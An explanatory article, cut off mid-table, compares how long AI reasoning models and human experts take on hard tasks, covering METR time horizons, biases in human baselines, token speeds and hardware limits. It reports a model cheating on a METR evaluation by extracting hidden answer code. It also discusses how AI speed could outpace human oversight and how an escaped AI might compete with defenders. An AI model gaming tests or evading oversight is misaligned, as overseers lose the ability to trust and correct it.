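# How long AI reasoning models take on hard tasks compared with human experts

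## What is being compared when AI and human completion times are set side by side?

The most capable language models now carry out programming, mathematical and research tasks that take human experts hours or days. Forecasts about AI often depend partly on how quickly these systems work, since a system that does a day's work in an hour can get through many more rounds of trial and error in a year than a human team can. Checking whether AI is that fast requires comparing its completion time with a person's, but the two times are usually measured in quite different ways.

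### Tokens, agents and the clock

A language model handles text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough average of 75 English words per 100 tokens. Different models divide the same text differently, so speeds in tokens per second are only roughly comparable between models.

The model produces its output one token at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, selects one, appends it, and repeats. Token 500 can't be computed until token 499 has been selected, because token 499 is part of the input. The speed at which one such chain grows, called the serial speed, depends on the chips and on how the provider runs them. A provider that serves thousands of chains at once produces far more tokens per second in total (its throughput), but this doesn't shorten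 the wait for any single answer.

Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Like any other output, those steps take time to generate, even when the user never sees them, so a two-line answer can take several minutes. OpenAI counts hidden reasoning tokens as output and bills for them.

An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness, meaning the software around the model, sends the model a prompt. The model either answers or requests a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message for the user instead of requesting another call, which may be after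 hundreds of calls. Because each query includes the results so far, the steps happen in sequence, as the tokens do.

Some of an agent's tokens need not lengthen the wait. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describe a harness called Triframe in which the model writes a plan, proposes six possible commands and scores each of them twice, after which the harness executes the best one. A harness that requested all six proposals simultaneously would wait only for the slowest of them. What matters for the clock is the critical path, the longest run of steps that must happen one after another. The time an AI takes is then a sum:

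> AI wall-clock time = (tokens on the critical path ÷ serial speed) + time waiting for tools + time queueing or waiting for people

Wall-clock time here means the time elapsed from receiving the task to delivering the result. The speed ratio is the human's wall-clock time divided by the AI's on the same task, so a ratio above 1 means the AI is faster.

Suppose an agent writes 24,000 tokens, or about 18,000 words, at 80 tokens a second. That takes 5 minutes, and waiting for test runs adds another 10, for a total of 15 minutes. If a person needs 60 minutes for the same task, the speed ratio is 4. Generating tokens twice as fast would save only 2.5 minutes and raise the ratio to 4.8. Even with an infinitely fast model, the ratio could not exceed 6, because the tests would still take 10 minutes. If the agent also has to wait 45 minutes for someone to answer a question, its total rises to 60 minutes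 and the ratio falls to 1.

### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known figures that link AI to human working time are METR's time horizons, and people very often misread them as running times. METR gives agents a set of software tasks for which it has a human completion time, and records whether each attempt succeeds. It then fits a curve for each agent, which one can write as

> probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

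where t is the time the task takes a human expert, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The AI's own running time appears nowhere in the formula. It enters the procedure only as a cap, because METR stops runs that exceed a limit on tokens or time.

An agent with a two-hour horizon might therefore take ten minutes or ten hours on a task that takes a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the horizon as a measure of difficulty and reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, but gives no exact times. In a January note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026), one of the original paper's main authors defines the horizon as the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

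Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) later reported that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This claim is about which tasks the models can complete, but it is easy to misread as a claim about how long they take. It would hold whether a model's run lasted an hour or a month.

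The word "serial" in the definition excludes work that people could divide up and do in parallel. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people or copies of a model could finish them all within an hour. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that only someone who knows the earlier work can understand.

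### Hours of work, elapsed hours and calendar days

METR measures human times in working hours. Kwa and colleagues set a month at 167 working hours, while a calendar month has about 730 hours, all of which an agent can in principle use. A person who starts a task at 9 a.m. on Monday and finishes at 5 p.m. on Tuesday may have worked 16 hours, but 32 hours have passed. If an agent needs 4 hours for the same task, the person takes 4 times as long in working hours and 8 times as long in elapsed time. For tasks shorter than a working day, the two measures are nearly equal, provided nobody interrupts the person. For longer tasks, a ratio based on human working hours understates how much sooner the AI finishes.

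Agent-hours measure the total work AI agents do, so they don't show how long any one task took. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous AI work as one agent workday, and that its agents complete 5.7 of these workdays per researcher per day. That is about 46 agent-hours in a 24-hour day, which is possible because most of the researchers run at least four agents at once.

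Calendar time can also exceed both kinds of hours. METR estimates that the thousand or so agent runs in one of its evaluations should take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need fixing, and people must check suspicious runs.

### Where the human times come from

Most of METR's human times come from contractors, though its own staff supplied the times for tasks of a few seconds. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, or baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. For the longer tasks, the contractors were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They worked in the same environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens, and on most of these tasks they earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other contractors' times.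 Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the results rest on a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

The most serious difficulty in comparing speeds is that people already on the job have context that newcomers lack. Kwa and colleagues had both maintainers and outside contractors fix real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. On one issue, a maintainer took 5 minutes and a contractor took 81, and both received full marks. An agent that took 10 minutes would be eight times as fast as the contractor but half as fast as the maintainer. Only four issues have times for both groups, so the exact range deserves little weight, but the gap is large enough to change whether the agent or the human appears faster.

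METR designs its ordinary tasks to need little context, which should narrow the gap, and it recommends reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. But in recordings of 50 attempts, the researchers found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors still spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR also acknowledges in its January note that top engineers, such as employees of AI laboratories, would be faster than its contractors. This overhead and the difference in skill both inflate the speed ratio when it is used to compare an agent with an expert insider.

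Counting only successes, by contrast, makes humans look too fast. Of the 558 attempts on the longer tasks, 286 succeeded, and METR normally leaves out the rest when it calculates a task's time. If someone gives up after six hours, the task would take that person more than six hours, but the average excludes the attempt. The pay scheme made this worse, because it rewarded contractors for guessing quickly or abandoning a task for one where they expected to earn more. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, someone who wrote one of the tasks adds that METR mostly cut attempts off at eight hours, and concludes that the times for hard tasks are at least slightly too low. METR excludes failures because many people failed for reasons irrelevant to a model, such as boredom or interruption. This seems a fair reason when the aim is to rate difficulty, but the exclusion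 still biases a speed ratio.

The choice of average also matters a little. METR uses the geometric mean of successful attempts. For two attempts of 30 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the arithmetic mean is 75. According to METR, switching to the arithmetic mean would raise its averages by about 25%. The geometric mean suits times that differ by multiples, but an employer adding up payroll hours would want the arithmetic mean.

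A researcher estimates the human time for a task when no contractor succeeded at it or METR never asked one to try. This is usual for long tasks. In its January update of the task set, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A task contributor found that METR based its estimate for his task mainly on the hours a single playtester reported.

The resulting error is large. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 4. If a speed ratio of 4 is based on one person's attempt, the true ratio could easily be 1.3 or 12. Averages over many tasks are much more reliable, as long as the errors are not all in the same direction.

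It is unclear whether the human times for the longest tasks are too short or too long. Kwa and colleagues suspected they were too short, since often fewer than half of the contractors succeeded and only the successful contractors' times counted. In its later analysis, METR judged most of them to be too long, because when estimates are noisy, the tasks ranked longest tend to be those whose times were overestimated. Both effects are real, and nobody has measured which is stronger.

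Another kind of human time is a fixed limit. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives contestants four and a half hours for three problems, and a comparison with AI may use that limit as the human time even though some contestants finish early. This overstates how long humans take relative to the AI. METR's data include a similar case in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. People had eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR assigned every problem a length of eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of those who had worked for seven to nine hours. An agent may stop once it passes that mark, whereas the people kept trying to improve their scores.

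### The same filter on the AI side

Statements about how fast agents are usually refer to the tasks they completed, which hides the time that failed runs consume. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p, takes time s when it succeeds and time f when it fails, and starts afresh after each failure. On average it fails (1 − p)/p times before its first success, so the expected time to a correct result is

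> s + f × (1 − p) / p

Suppose successful runs take 15 minutes, as in the earlier example, failed runs take 40, and each run has an even chance of success. The expected time to a correct answer is then 55 minutes, because one failed run precedes a success on average. Compared with a person who needs an hour, the AI's speed advantage drops from a factor of 4 to about 1.1. Even this assumes that a verifier, which is a test or person able to tell correct answers from wrong ones, catches every failure immediately.

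Retrying a failed task may not help. METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes its time horizon. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent always fails a task, a person eventually has to do it, so the total time is the agent's time plus the full human time. A timing study that excludes failed runs omits these tasks entirely and covers only those the agent can complete at least some of the time.

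What counts as a success also affects the comparison. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Such a run may well be quick, and counting it as a success would raise both the speed ratio and the success rate. Work done without cheating can also pass too easily. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. If someone has to repair code that passed the tests, the repair time should be included in the AI's total.

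## Why are AI workers expected to be much faster than people, and who disputes it?

Most forecasts of fast AI workers divide the rate at which a model produces text by a rate at which people think, read or write. Forecasters use different human rates, which explains much of the difference between their results.

### Where the large numbers come from

In 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, forecast what a large language model might be like in 2030. He took 380 words a minute as the rate of human thought. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote about 1,200 words a minute, roughly three times that rate, while the more capable GPT-4 wrote about 370, no faster than a person. Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030 was 5 times human speed, with a range of 0.5 to 20, because he expected little practical benefit from going much faster. He added that an operator could raise the speed from 5 to 125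 times human speed by paying five times as much for each calculation.

At his figure of 1.33 tokens per word, the human rate converts as follows:

> 380 words a minute × 1.33 tokens per word ÷ 60 ≈ 8.4 tokens a second

Five times that rate is about 42 tokens a second, and 125 times is about 1,050.

The number of words processed is probably not a good measure of thought. People do some of their thinking without words, and a model may need more words than a person to reach the same conclusion. A model that produces words five times as fast as a person but needs ten times as many would take twice as long to answer. The extra words mattered less in 2023, before reasoning models, when Steinhardt observed that models got stuck after a few thousand tokens of reasoning. He also warned against picturing the 2030 model as a "sped-up human", since it would fail at some tasks that people find easy.

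Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a higher figure in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, runs as millions of copies, and takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He kept that range in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. His support for it is a footnote in the first essay, where he says that AI systems can read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds.

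Writing a 400-word page in 20 seconds means writing 20 words a second. That is about 20 times as fast as someone typing one word a second, but only about 3 times Steinhardt's rate of human thought. Reading the page in two seconds is about 32 times Steinhardt's rate. Amodei's range therefore fits reading and typing quite well. It is much less reliable as an estimate of how soon a system would finish a scientific project, because most of that time is spent on other work. Amodei himself says that the response time of the outside world, including the software the system uses, may limit the system.

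AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and Lifland published with colleagues in April 2025, assumes even faster machines. Its fictional company uses 6% of its computing power in March 2027 to run 200,000 copies of a model at 30 times human thinking speed. Several copies work together as one programmer, and the workforce equals 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. In the scenario, this workforce speeds up progress in algorithms only fourfold, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to programming.

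AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* uses projected chip designs, memory bandwidth and model sizes to estimate that AI will run at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 430 by the end of that year. It describes the average as around 20 times human thinking speed. If that multiple refers to the 230 figure, people think at about 11.5 tokens a second, a third more than Steinhardt assumed. These estimates are for hardware that did not exist at the time, and the forecast describes itself as uncertain but informed.

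In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern describes a demonstration in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, running at 1,500 tokens a second on hardware from the chip company Cerebras, finished a small programming task in about 1.5 seconds. He wouldn't be surprised if the same task could take about 10 milliseconds. Engineers would shorten the model's reasoning, remove or merge its layers, give it a vocabulary so large that a few tokens make up a whole program, and build chips with the model wired into them. Ten such models could then work on the task at the same time, with another choosing the best result.

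Nobody has combined these changes, and several could make the model less capable. Gwern hopes to offset that loss by picking the best of several attempts. His estimate shows that physical limits allow much faster models, but not that anyone would pay for such a machine. He doubts there would ever be a need to write complicated programs that quickly.

### Erdil's objection

A popular argument for much larger speed advantages is that synapses in the brain typically fire 1 to 100 times a second, while an AI chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, so a machine should think millions of times faster. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil (2024) argues that the clock rate is close to irrelevant because a chip does almost nothing useful in one tick.

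His calculation concerns the A100, an Nvidia chip that was already common in 2024. The chip needs about 4.5 microseconds to do any matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, and about 100 microseconds to do one that makes good use of its capacity. A large model has around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen in order. One forward pass, the calculation that yields one token, therefore takes

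> 200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

or 50 tokens a second within one chain. At the A100's clock rate of 1.41 billion ticks a second, each token takes about 28 million ticks. Even someone who generously allowed 1,000 ticks for the work of one neural spike, and concluded that machines think 10,000 times faster, would be using a number with no connection to how language models run.

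Erdil's 50 tokens a second is slightly more than the 42 implied by Steinhardt's forecast for 2030, so the two largely agree on model speed but disagree about what it means. The table puts the four figures on one scale, using Steinhardt's rate of 8.4 tokens a second for human thought and assuming 400 words per page for Amodei's figure.

| Source | AI speed, tokens a second | Speed advantage stated | Advantage at 8.4 tokens a second |
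|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, median for 2030 | 42 | 5 | 5 |
| Amodei, writing a page | about 27 | 10 to 100 | about 3 |
| AI 2027, early 2027 | 230 | about 20 | about 27 |
| Erdil, early 2024 | 50 | none | about 6 |

The 20 milliseconds result from running chips efficiently, as a provider with many customers wants to do, and are not a physical minimum. An operator who spread the model over enough chips that each multiplication took only 4.5 microseconds would get about 1,100 tokens a second, ignoring the time the chips need to exchange results. The Cerebras demonstration was faster still, though it used a fairly small model. Providers' speeds have changed a good deal since 2024.

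One commenter on the post, who works on AI chips, went much further and proposed a separate circuit for every connection in the model, which he thought could run about a million times faster than the brain. Someone replied that signals would take too long to cross such a large device, and that later layers must wait for earlier ones. The commenter stood by his design but conceded that nobody would build it, because slower systems that share hardware make more money.

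Erdil's point about quality is harder to answer. Removing layers makes a model faster but less capable, and a program that emits random tokens could be faster than any model. In Steinhardt's measurements, GPT-3.5 produced text about three times as fast as GPT-4, but Erdil would say that GPT-4 thinks faster on difficult tasks because it is more likely to make progress. He argues that if tokens per second measured thinking speed, a calculator would also think faster than GPT-4.

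This trade-off applies to the models and chips available at any one time, but better models need not be slower than the ones they replace. Amodei observes that improvements in chips have roughly offset the growth in model size, so models have become more capable while running at about the same speed.

Erdil's preferred measure, arithmetic operations per second, is less convincing. He puts the brain at about 10^15, on a par with Nvidia's H100 chip. A forward pass of a leading model took between 10^11 and 10^12 operations, so a brain's worth of arithmetic could produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concludes that the models of 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. But no person produces anything like 1,000 tokens a second. As another commenter objected, a chip's rating measures how many results one can get out of it, while the brain's figure is a guess at what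 goes on inside. Total arithmetic is a reasonable guide to throughput but not to latency, the wait for a single answer.

Erdil takes a milder position in the comments than in the post. He accepts that AIs can think faster than people, and denies only that they are ten million times faster, or that they were already faster at the time after adjusting for quality. One commenter predicted that AIs would sooner or later think and act at least 10 to 100 times faster than a human. Erdil replied that this was too ill-defined to be true, and that anything like it would come from higher throughput or better software rather than lower latency. The commenter then gave the example of an AI that does everything a startup founder does, from reading up on tax law to redesigning the product, 10 to 100 times faster than a good human founder, except while waiting for other people, and said this might be decades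 away. The two disagree more about what would cause such a speedup than about whether it might eventually happen.

### Can an AI match experts and still be slower?

One commenter in the thread claimed that whenever an AI has managed to do a task at all, it has done it far faster than people. Another defended a weaker version and could not think of a case where an AI outperformed people but took longer than they did, except possibly correspondence chess, in which players take days over a move.

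Erdil replied with the example of chess programs in 1997. IBM's Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it needed a supercomputer. Programs on ordinary computers were rated only 2400 to 2500, well below Kasparov. Erdil argued that these programs would have matched the best players if given orders of magnitude more time than a human.

The defender of the weaker claim answered that extra time helped people more. Human players examined only a few well-chosen moves, so they could follow the important lines very deeply, whereas programs had to search a number of positions that multiplied with every move ahead. A home computer might also have had just 16 megabytes of memory, and would have run out. On this view, Erdil had made the machine look capable only by fixing the human's time and giving the machine unlimited time.

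Erdil has the stronger argument. A machine is slower than a person if it takes longer to reach the same quality, so the comparison has to hold the human's time fixed and let the machine's vary. A third commenter made the same point in his defence. An ordinary computer with enough memory can do the same calculations as a supercomputer and choose the same moves, but it takes longer. If it ran at a thousandth of the speed, a move that took the supercomputer three minutes would take it 50 hours. Nobody in the thread cited a match played this way, and a real 1997 machine might not have had enough memory, so the example is based on reasoning rather than a test. It still refutes the idea that AI must be faster at whatever it can do.

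Erdil also explained why the idea seems so plausible. People tend to say that a machine can do a task once it beats experts under normal conditions, which include a time limit. For example, people didn't say computers had mastered the board game Go until they could beat experts within the time limits of a normal game.

Erdil's opponents are right that the claim becomes trivial if unlimited time counts, since a machine could then play superhuman chess as soon as someone had written down a method for searching every line of play. They are also right that the slow period has tended to be short. One commenter noted that computers have sped up so much over the decades that they now do very quickly anything they did slowly at a human level twenty years ago. Erdil granted some truth in this, though he didn't attribute it to serial speed.

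The correspondence chess argument is still relevant, even though it fails as a reply to Erdil. If people gain more from extra time than a machine does, the machine's advantage shrinks as the required quality rises, and may reverse. Another commenter suggested that future AIs that used search to improve their answers could be faster than people on easy tasks and slower on sufficiently hard ones. Developers have since trained reasoning models to spend far more tokens on hard problems, so it is now possible to measure whether this has happened.

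### Why the answer matters to arguments about AI risk

Fortune (2026) reports Amodei's warning that a "country of geniuses in a data center" could be the gravest national security threat in a century. The speed at which these AIs work affects whether anyone could notice a dangerous plan and stop it. If a laboratory's staff leave at 5 p.m. and return at 9 a.m., an AI working at human speed does 16 hours of work while they are away, or two working days. At 5 times human speed it does two 40-hour weeks of work, and at 30 times it does twelve. A person reading its logs in the morning would then have about a quarter of a year of one employee's work to review.

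Steinhardt guessed that the model he forecast for 2030 could work for several human days before someone had to correct it. At 5 times human speed, someone would have to check it every few hours. At 125 times, it would do three eight-hour days of work in under 12 minutes, and a human supervisor could hardly keep up.

Speed matters most when two sides are reacting to each other. Gwern points out that a trader who is a nanosecond faster may win most trades, and that a robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every round of rock-paper-scissors by seeing the other hand first. A fast machine can win such contests without being especially clever. But these contests last fractions of a second, and it isn't obvious how much we can learn from them about a cyberattack that takes weeks, let alone a political struggle.

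Defenders may have fast AIs too. The chip engineer in the thread argued that an AI that escaped onto ordinary hardware would be hopelessly slow compared with government systems running on specialised chips. Another commenter replied that this assumes such systems exist, can be trusted, and are free to act under their safety rules. An escaped AI might also find ways to use old hardware efficiently. If a person has to approve each step the defenders' AIs take, the AIs can act only as fast as that person approves the steps.

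Limited computing power also forces a choice between fast AIs and many AIs. AI 2027 calculates that 1,000 of its projected 2027 chips could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The 1,000 copies would each be 30 times as fast but together produce about a fifteenth as much text.

Steinhardt's post describes the same choice between more copies and faster ones, but it seems to overstate how many copies could run at the higher speed. It gives 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed, or 360,000 at 125 times. Under his rule, which exchanges 125 copies for one that is 25 times as fast, the 360,000 should be 14,400.

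Whether a larger number of AIs or faster individual AIs would be more dangerous depends on the task. Searching thousands of programs for security flaws is easy to split up, so a large group of AIs working at human speed could finish before the defenders had organised a response. AI 2027 describes a threat of this kind, from thousands of copies that are each slightly worse than the best human hackers. Erdil's emphasis on total computing power is right for that work. Extra copies help much less when each step depends on the last one, and a person's chance of intervening then depends on how fast a single AI gets through the steps.

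## How fast can a model produce one token after another?

In the simplest case, each forward pass through a model yields one token, so the model's serial speed is the number of passes it can finish in a second. A provider can shorten each pass by spreading the model over more chips, but only up to a limit set largely by the delays in passing signals between chips.

### Where the time goes in one pass

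Each layer of a traditional large language model performs four large multiplications one after another, two for attention (the part of the model that uses information from earlier tokens) and two for further processing. Each one multiplies the numbers that represent the current token by a table of weights, the values the model learned in training. Llama 3 70B, an open Meta model with 70 billion weights, has 80 layers, so it must perform 320 of these multiplications in a row for every token.

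In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a paper for the research institute Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) calculates how long such a pass takes on real chips. He divides the time into arithmetic, reading from memory, sending data between chips, and fixed delays. The rough budget below applies his figures to Llama 3 70B writing a single chain on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

Reading the weights takes longest. A chip's cores can hold very little data, so they have to read the weights from the chip's main memory again for every pass. At two bytes each, the weights take up 140 GB, or 17.5 GB on each of eight chips. An H100 reads at most 3.3 TB a second, so reading them takes at least 5.3 milliseconds. The arithmetic requires two operations per weight. Eight chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second finish it in less than 0.02 milliseconds of computing time, and they can do it while the weights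 are still being read.

After each multiplication, the chips have to exchange their partial results and add them up before the next multiplication can start. The amount of data is tiny for a single chain, but Erdil estimates that with 100 chains on each chip, sending it adds about 16 microseconds to every exchange. Fixed delays apply regardless of the amount of data: about 4 microseconds to start a calculation, 6.8 to start an exchange, and in this case roughly 2 more for signals to pass from chip to chip. These delays total about 13 microseconds per multiplication, or 4.2 milliseconds over 320 multiplications.

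> 5.3 ms reading weights + 4.2 ms fixed delays = 9.5 ms per token, or about 105 tokens a second

Real services are slower because memory doesn't reach its rated speed and the chips serve many customers at once. Erdil's full model gives 69 tokens a second per chain when the same eight chips generate 127 chains in parallel.

A model reads a prompt much faster per token than it writes an answer. Finn's *How fast can an LLM go* explains that the model has the whole prompt from the start and can process its tokens in parallel.

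### What the figure of 42 tokens a second means

Epoch AI's summary, also called *Inference Economics of Language Models*, includes a short calculation that is easy to mistake for a speed limit. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so reading all of it once takes

> 80 GB ÷ 3.3 TB per second = 24 milliseconds, or about 42 passes a second

A chip that has to read its entire memory for every token can produce at most 42 tokens a second. A provider can raise that limit by giving each chip less to read. In the budget above, each chip holds only 17.5 GB of weights and reads them in 5.3 milliseconds.

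Above 42 tokens a second, an H100 doesn't have time to read all 80 GB of its memory for each token, so one with unlimited memory would be no faster or cheaper to use. Pipeline parallelism, which gives different chips different layers and passes the work down the line, also stops being worthwhile, because its main benefit when serving a model is that it saves memory. The calculation assumes one token per pass. The 50 tokens a second in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* is largely unrelated, because Erdil derived it from the time that efficient multiplications take.

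### Why providers serve many chains at once

A chip that writes a single chain spends nearly all its time reading from memory. Steinhardt's *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (2022) gives an example with 16 weight tables, half a gigabyte in total, on an older Nvidia chip, the A100. Reading the tables takes 330 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 1.6, so the chip's arithmetic units are busy 0.5% of the time. If the chip processes 256 inputs together, it still reads each table only once. Reading then takes 350 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 400. Each chain takes about a fifth longer, but the chip does 256 times the work.

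This practice, called batching, is the main reason a provider's throughput is a poor guide to serial speed. Beyond a certain batch size, arithmetic takes longer than reading from memory, so adding chains slows them all down without lowering the cost per token. Finn calculates that this point is at about 295 tokens per batch on a more recent chip.

Batching works less well for long chains. Attention needs stored numbers for every earlier token, and although all the chains in a batch share the weights, each has its own store of these numbers. For Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights, Erdil puts the store at about 360 KB per token. A chain of 100,000 tokens therefore needs 36 GB, which the chips have to read again for each new token. With more than seven such chains in the batch, the chips spend longer reading the stores than reading the weights. A long chain of thought on this kind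 of model therefore becomes slower or more expensive per token as it grows.

Newer designs greatly reduce the problem. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, stores about 60 KB per token. According to *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, DeepSeek's current large model needs a tenth of the storage of its predecessor, V3.2, for a million-token input.

### Trading many chains for one fast one

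Steinhardt's forecast that an operator could raise a model from 5 to 125 times human speed relies on a rule from his 2022 analysis. A provider cuts each weight table into square blocks with sides of length m, puts one block on each chip, and processes b chains together. For one multiplication, each chip then has

> 2m²b operations of arithmetic
> 4mb + 2m² bytes to read from and write to memory
> 4mb bytes to exchange with other chips

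Suppose the provider has chosen m and b so that all three take equally long and nothing sits idle. Dividing both m and b by k reduces the arithmetic by a factor of k³, because it contains three lengths multiplied together, but reduces the data to be moved by a factor of only k². Moving the data now takes longer than the arithmetic, so the multiplication takes 1/k² as long as before, and the arithmetic units are busy for only 1/k of that time.

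The smaller blocks also mean that one copy of the model occupies k² times as many chips, and each such group of chips serves k times fewer chains. On a fixed stock of chips, the number of chains therefore falls by k² × k = k³:

> throughput = (1/k³ as many chains) × (k² times the speed) = 1/k of what it was

With k = 2, one chain running four times as fast replaces eight chains, and each token costs twice as much. The forecast for 2030 used k = 5.

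Steinhardt estimated that each multiplication takes 4 to 5 microseconds on a large cluster of A100s. A model with 160 consecutive multiplications would therefore finish a pass in about 0.7 milliseconds, which is around 1,400 tokens a second even before applying the rule. He warned that fixed delays, which he put at 1 to 2 microseconds, would eventually stop the speed from rising.

### How delays between chips end the rule

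The derivation fails because fixed delays don't shrink along with the blocks. Erdil's figures for starting a calculation and an exchange add up to nearly 11 microseconds per multiplication, several times what Steinhardt allowed. Adding chips doesn't reduce these delays, which total 1.7 milliseconds over 160 multiplications, more than twice Steinhardt's estimate for the entire pass.

Extra chips in fact add to the delay, because the partial results have to travel through more of them. Erdil shows this with a simplified model that ignores limits on how much data the network can carry. For a single chain,

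> time per token = 2 × multiplications × time per hop × (√chips − 1) + bytes of weights ÷ (chips × memory bandwidth)

Here a hop is a signal passing from one chip to the next, which takes about a microsecond. The square root appears because each exchange involves only one row or column of the grid of blocks. As the number of chips grows, the reading time on the right shrinks and the travel time on the left rises. For Llama 3 70B, the formula gives about 155 tokens a second on 8 chips, 234 on 26 chips, and 162 on 100. The model is fastest on 26 chips, so spending more money on extra chips would not speed it up.

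Even those figures are optimistic, because the simplified model leaves out the time it takes to start each exchange. Erdil's full model includes that time and gives a maximum of 152 tokens a second, with each weight stored in one byte instead of two.

The same formula yields two rules of thumb. At the best number of chips, the time per token is roughly proportional to

> (multiplications × time per hop)^(2/3) × (bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth)^(1/3)

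Speed therefore rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth makes a model only about 26% faster. Halving the delay per hop would make it about 59% faster, and so would halving the number of multiplications that must run one after another. Google's PaLM models did something like the second by running the two halves of each layer at the same time.

The other rule is that speed falls with the square root of model size, so a model four times as large runs at half the speed. It also assumes that the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the number of weights, as it roughly did in one well-known family of models. Google's best times for three PaLM models fit the rule very well: 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Erdil cautions that this agreement is partly luck, because the effects he left out roughly cancel. The rule also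 applies only to dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights per token.

Better chips have increased speed only gradually. Erdil calculates that each new generation from the V100 to the H100 raised speed at a given cost per token by around 25%. According to SemiAnalysis' *Reasoning model*, Nvidia systems that closely link 72 chips produce up to 4.4 times as many tokens per chip as eight-chip machines when both run DeepSeek R1 at 125 tokens a second for each user. Closer links make a given speed cheaper, but that doesn't necessarily raise the maximum speed.

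### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding partly avoids the need for one full pass per token. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model then computes its own probability for each of them in a single pass. If the large model gives a token probability p and the small one gave it q, the procedure accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the guess and draws a replacement token from a corrected set of probabilities. The output follows exactly the same probabilities as text from the large model alone, so no quality is lost.

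Checking four tokens takes hardly longer than writing one, since most of a pass goes on reading weights and on fixed delays. If the procedure accepts each token with probability a and the small model guesses g tokens at a time, Erdil gives the average number of tokens per round as

> (1 − a^g) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and g = 4, each round produces an average of 2.95 tokens. If a pass of the small model takes a tenth as long as a pass of the large one, the round takes 1.4 times as long as an ordinary pass, so text appears about 2.1 times as fast. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. At a rate of 0.8 and the same cost per token, his full model predicts a 66% increase in speed for Llama 3 70B and a doubling for the 405-billion-weight version.

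The gain depends on how predictable the text is. Routine code is probably easier to guess than an unusual argument, so the hardest passages of a chain of thought may benefit least. Providers already use the technique, and DeepSeek released a module for it with its current large model. Published speeds may therefore already include the doubling, so applying it again could count it twice.

### Speeds and prices in late 2026

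Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, regularly measures the speeds that ordinary customers get. Its *LLM Leaderboard* from early November 2026 covers more than 250 models and settings, and rates many of them on an Intelligence Index that combines tests of programming, science and professional work. Every setting that scored above 50 ran at between 51 and 139 tokens a second. That is about 6 to 17 times the 8.4 tokens a second that Steinhardt took as the rate of human thought, and already more than the 42 tokens a second he forecast for 2030. It is well below the 230 that AI 2027 projected for early 2027, although a laboratory could run its models faster for itself than for its customers.

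The table lists some of these figures, along with fast services whose speed or price comes from other sources. "Per task" is the average cost of one Intelligence Index task.

| Model or service | Tokens a second | Intelligence Index | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 89 | 60 | $7.76 per task | Nov 2026 |
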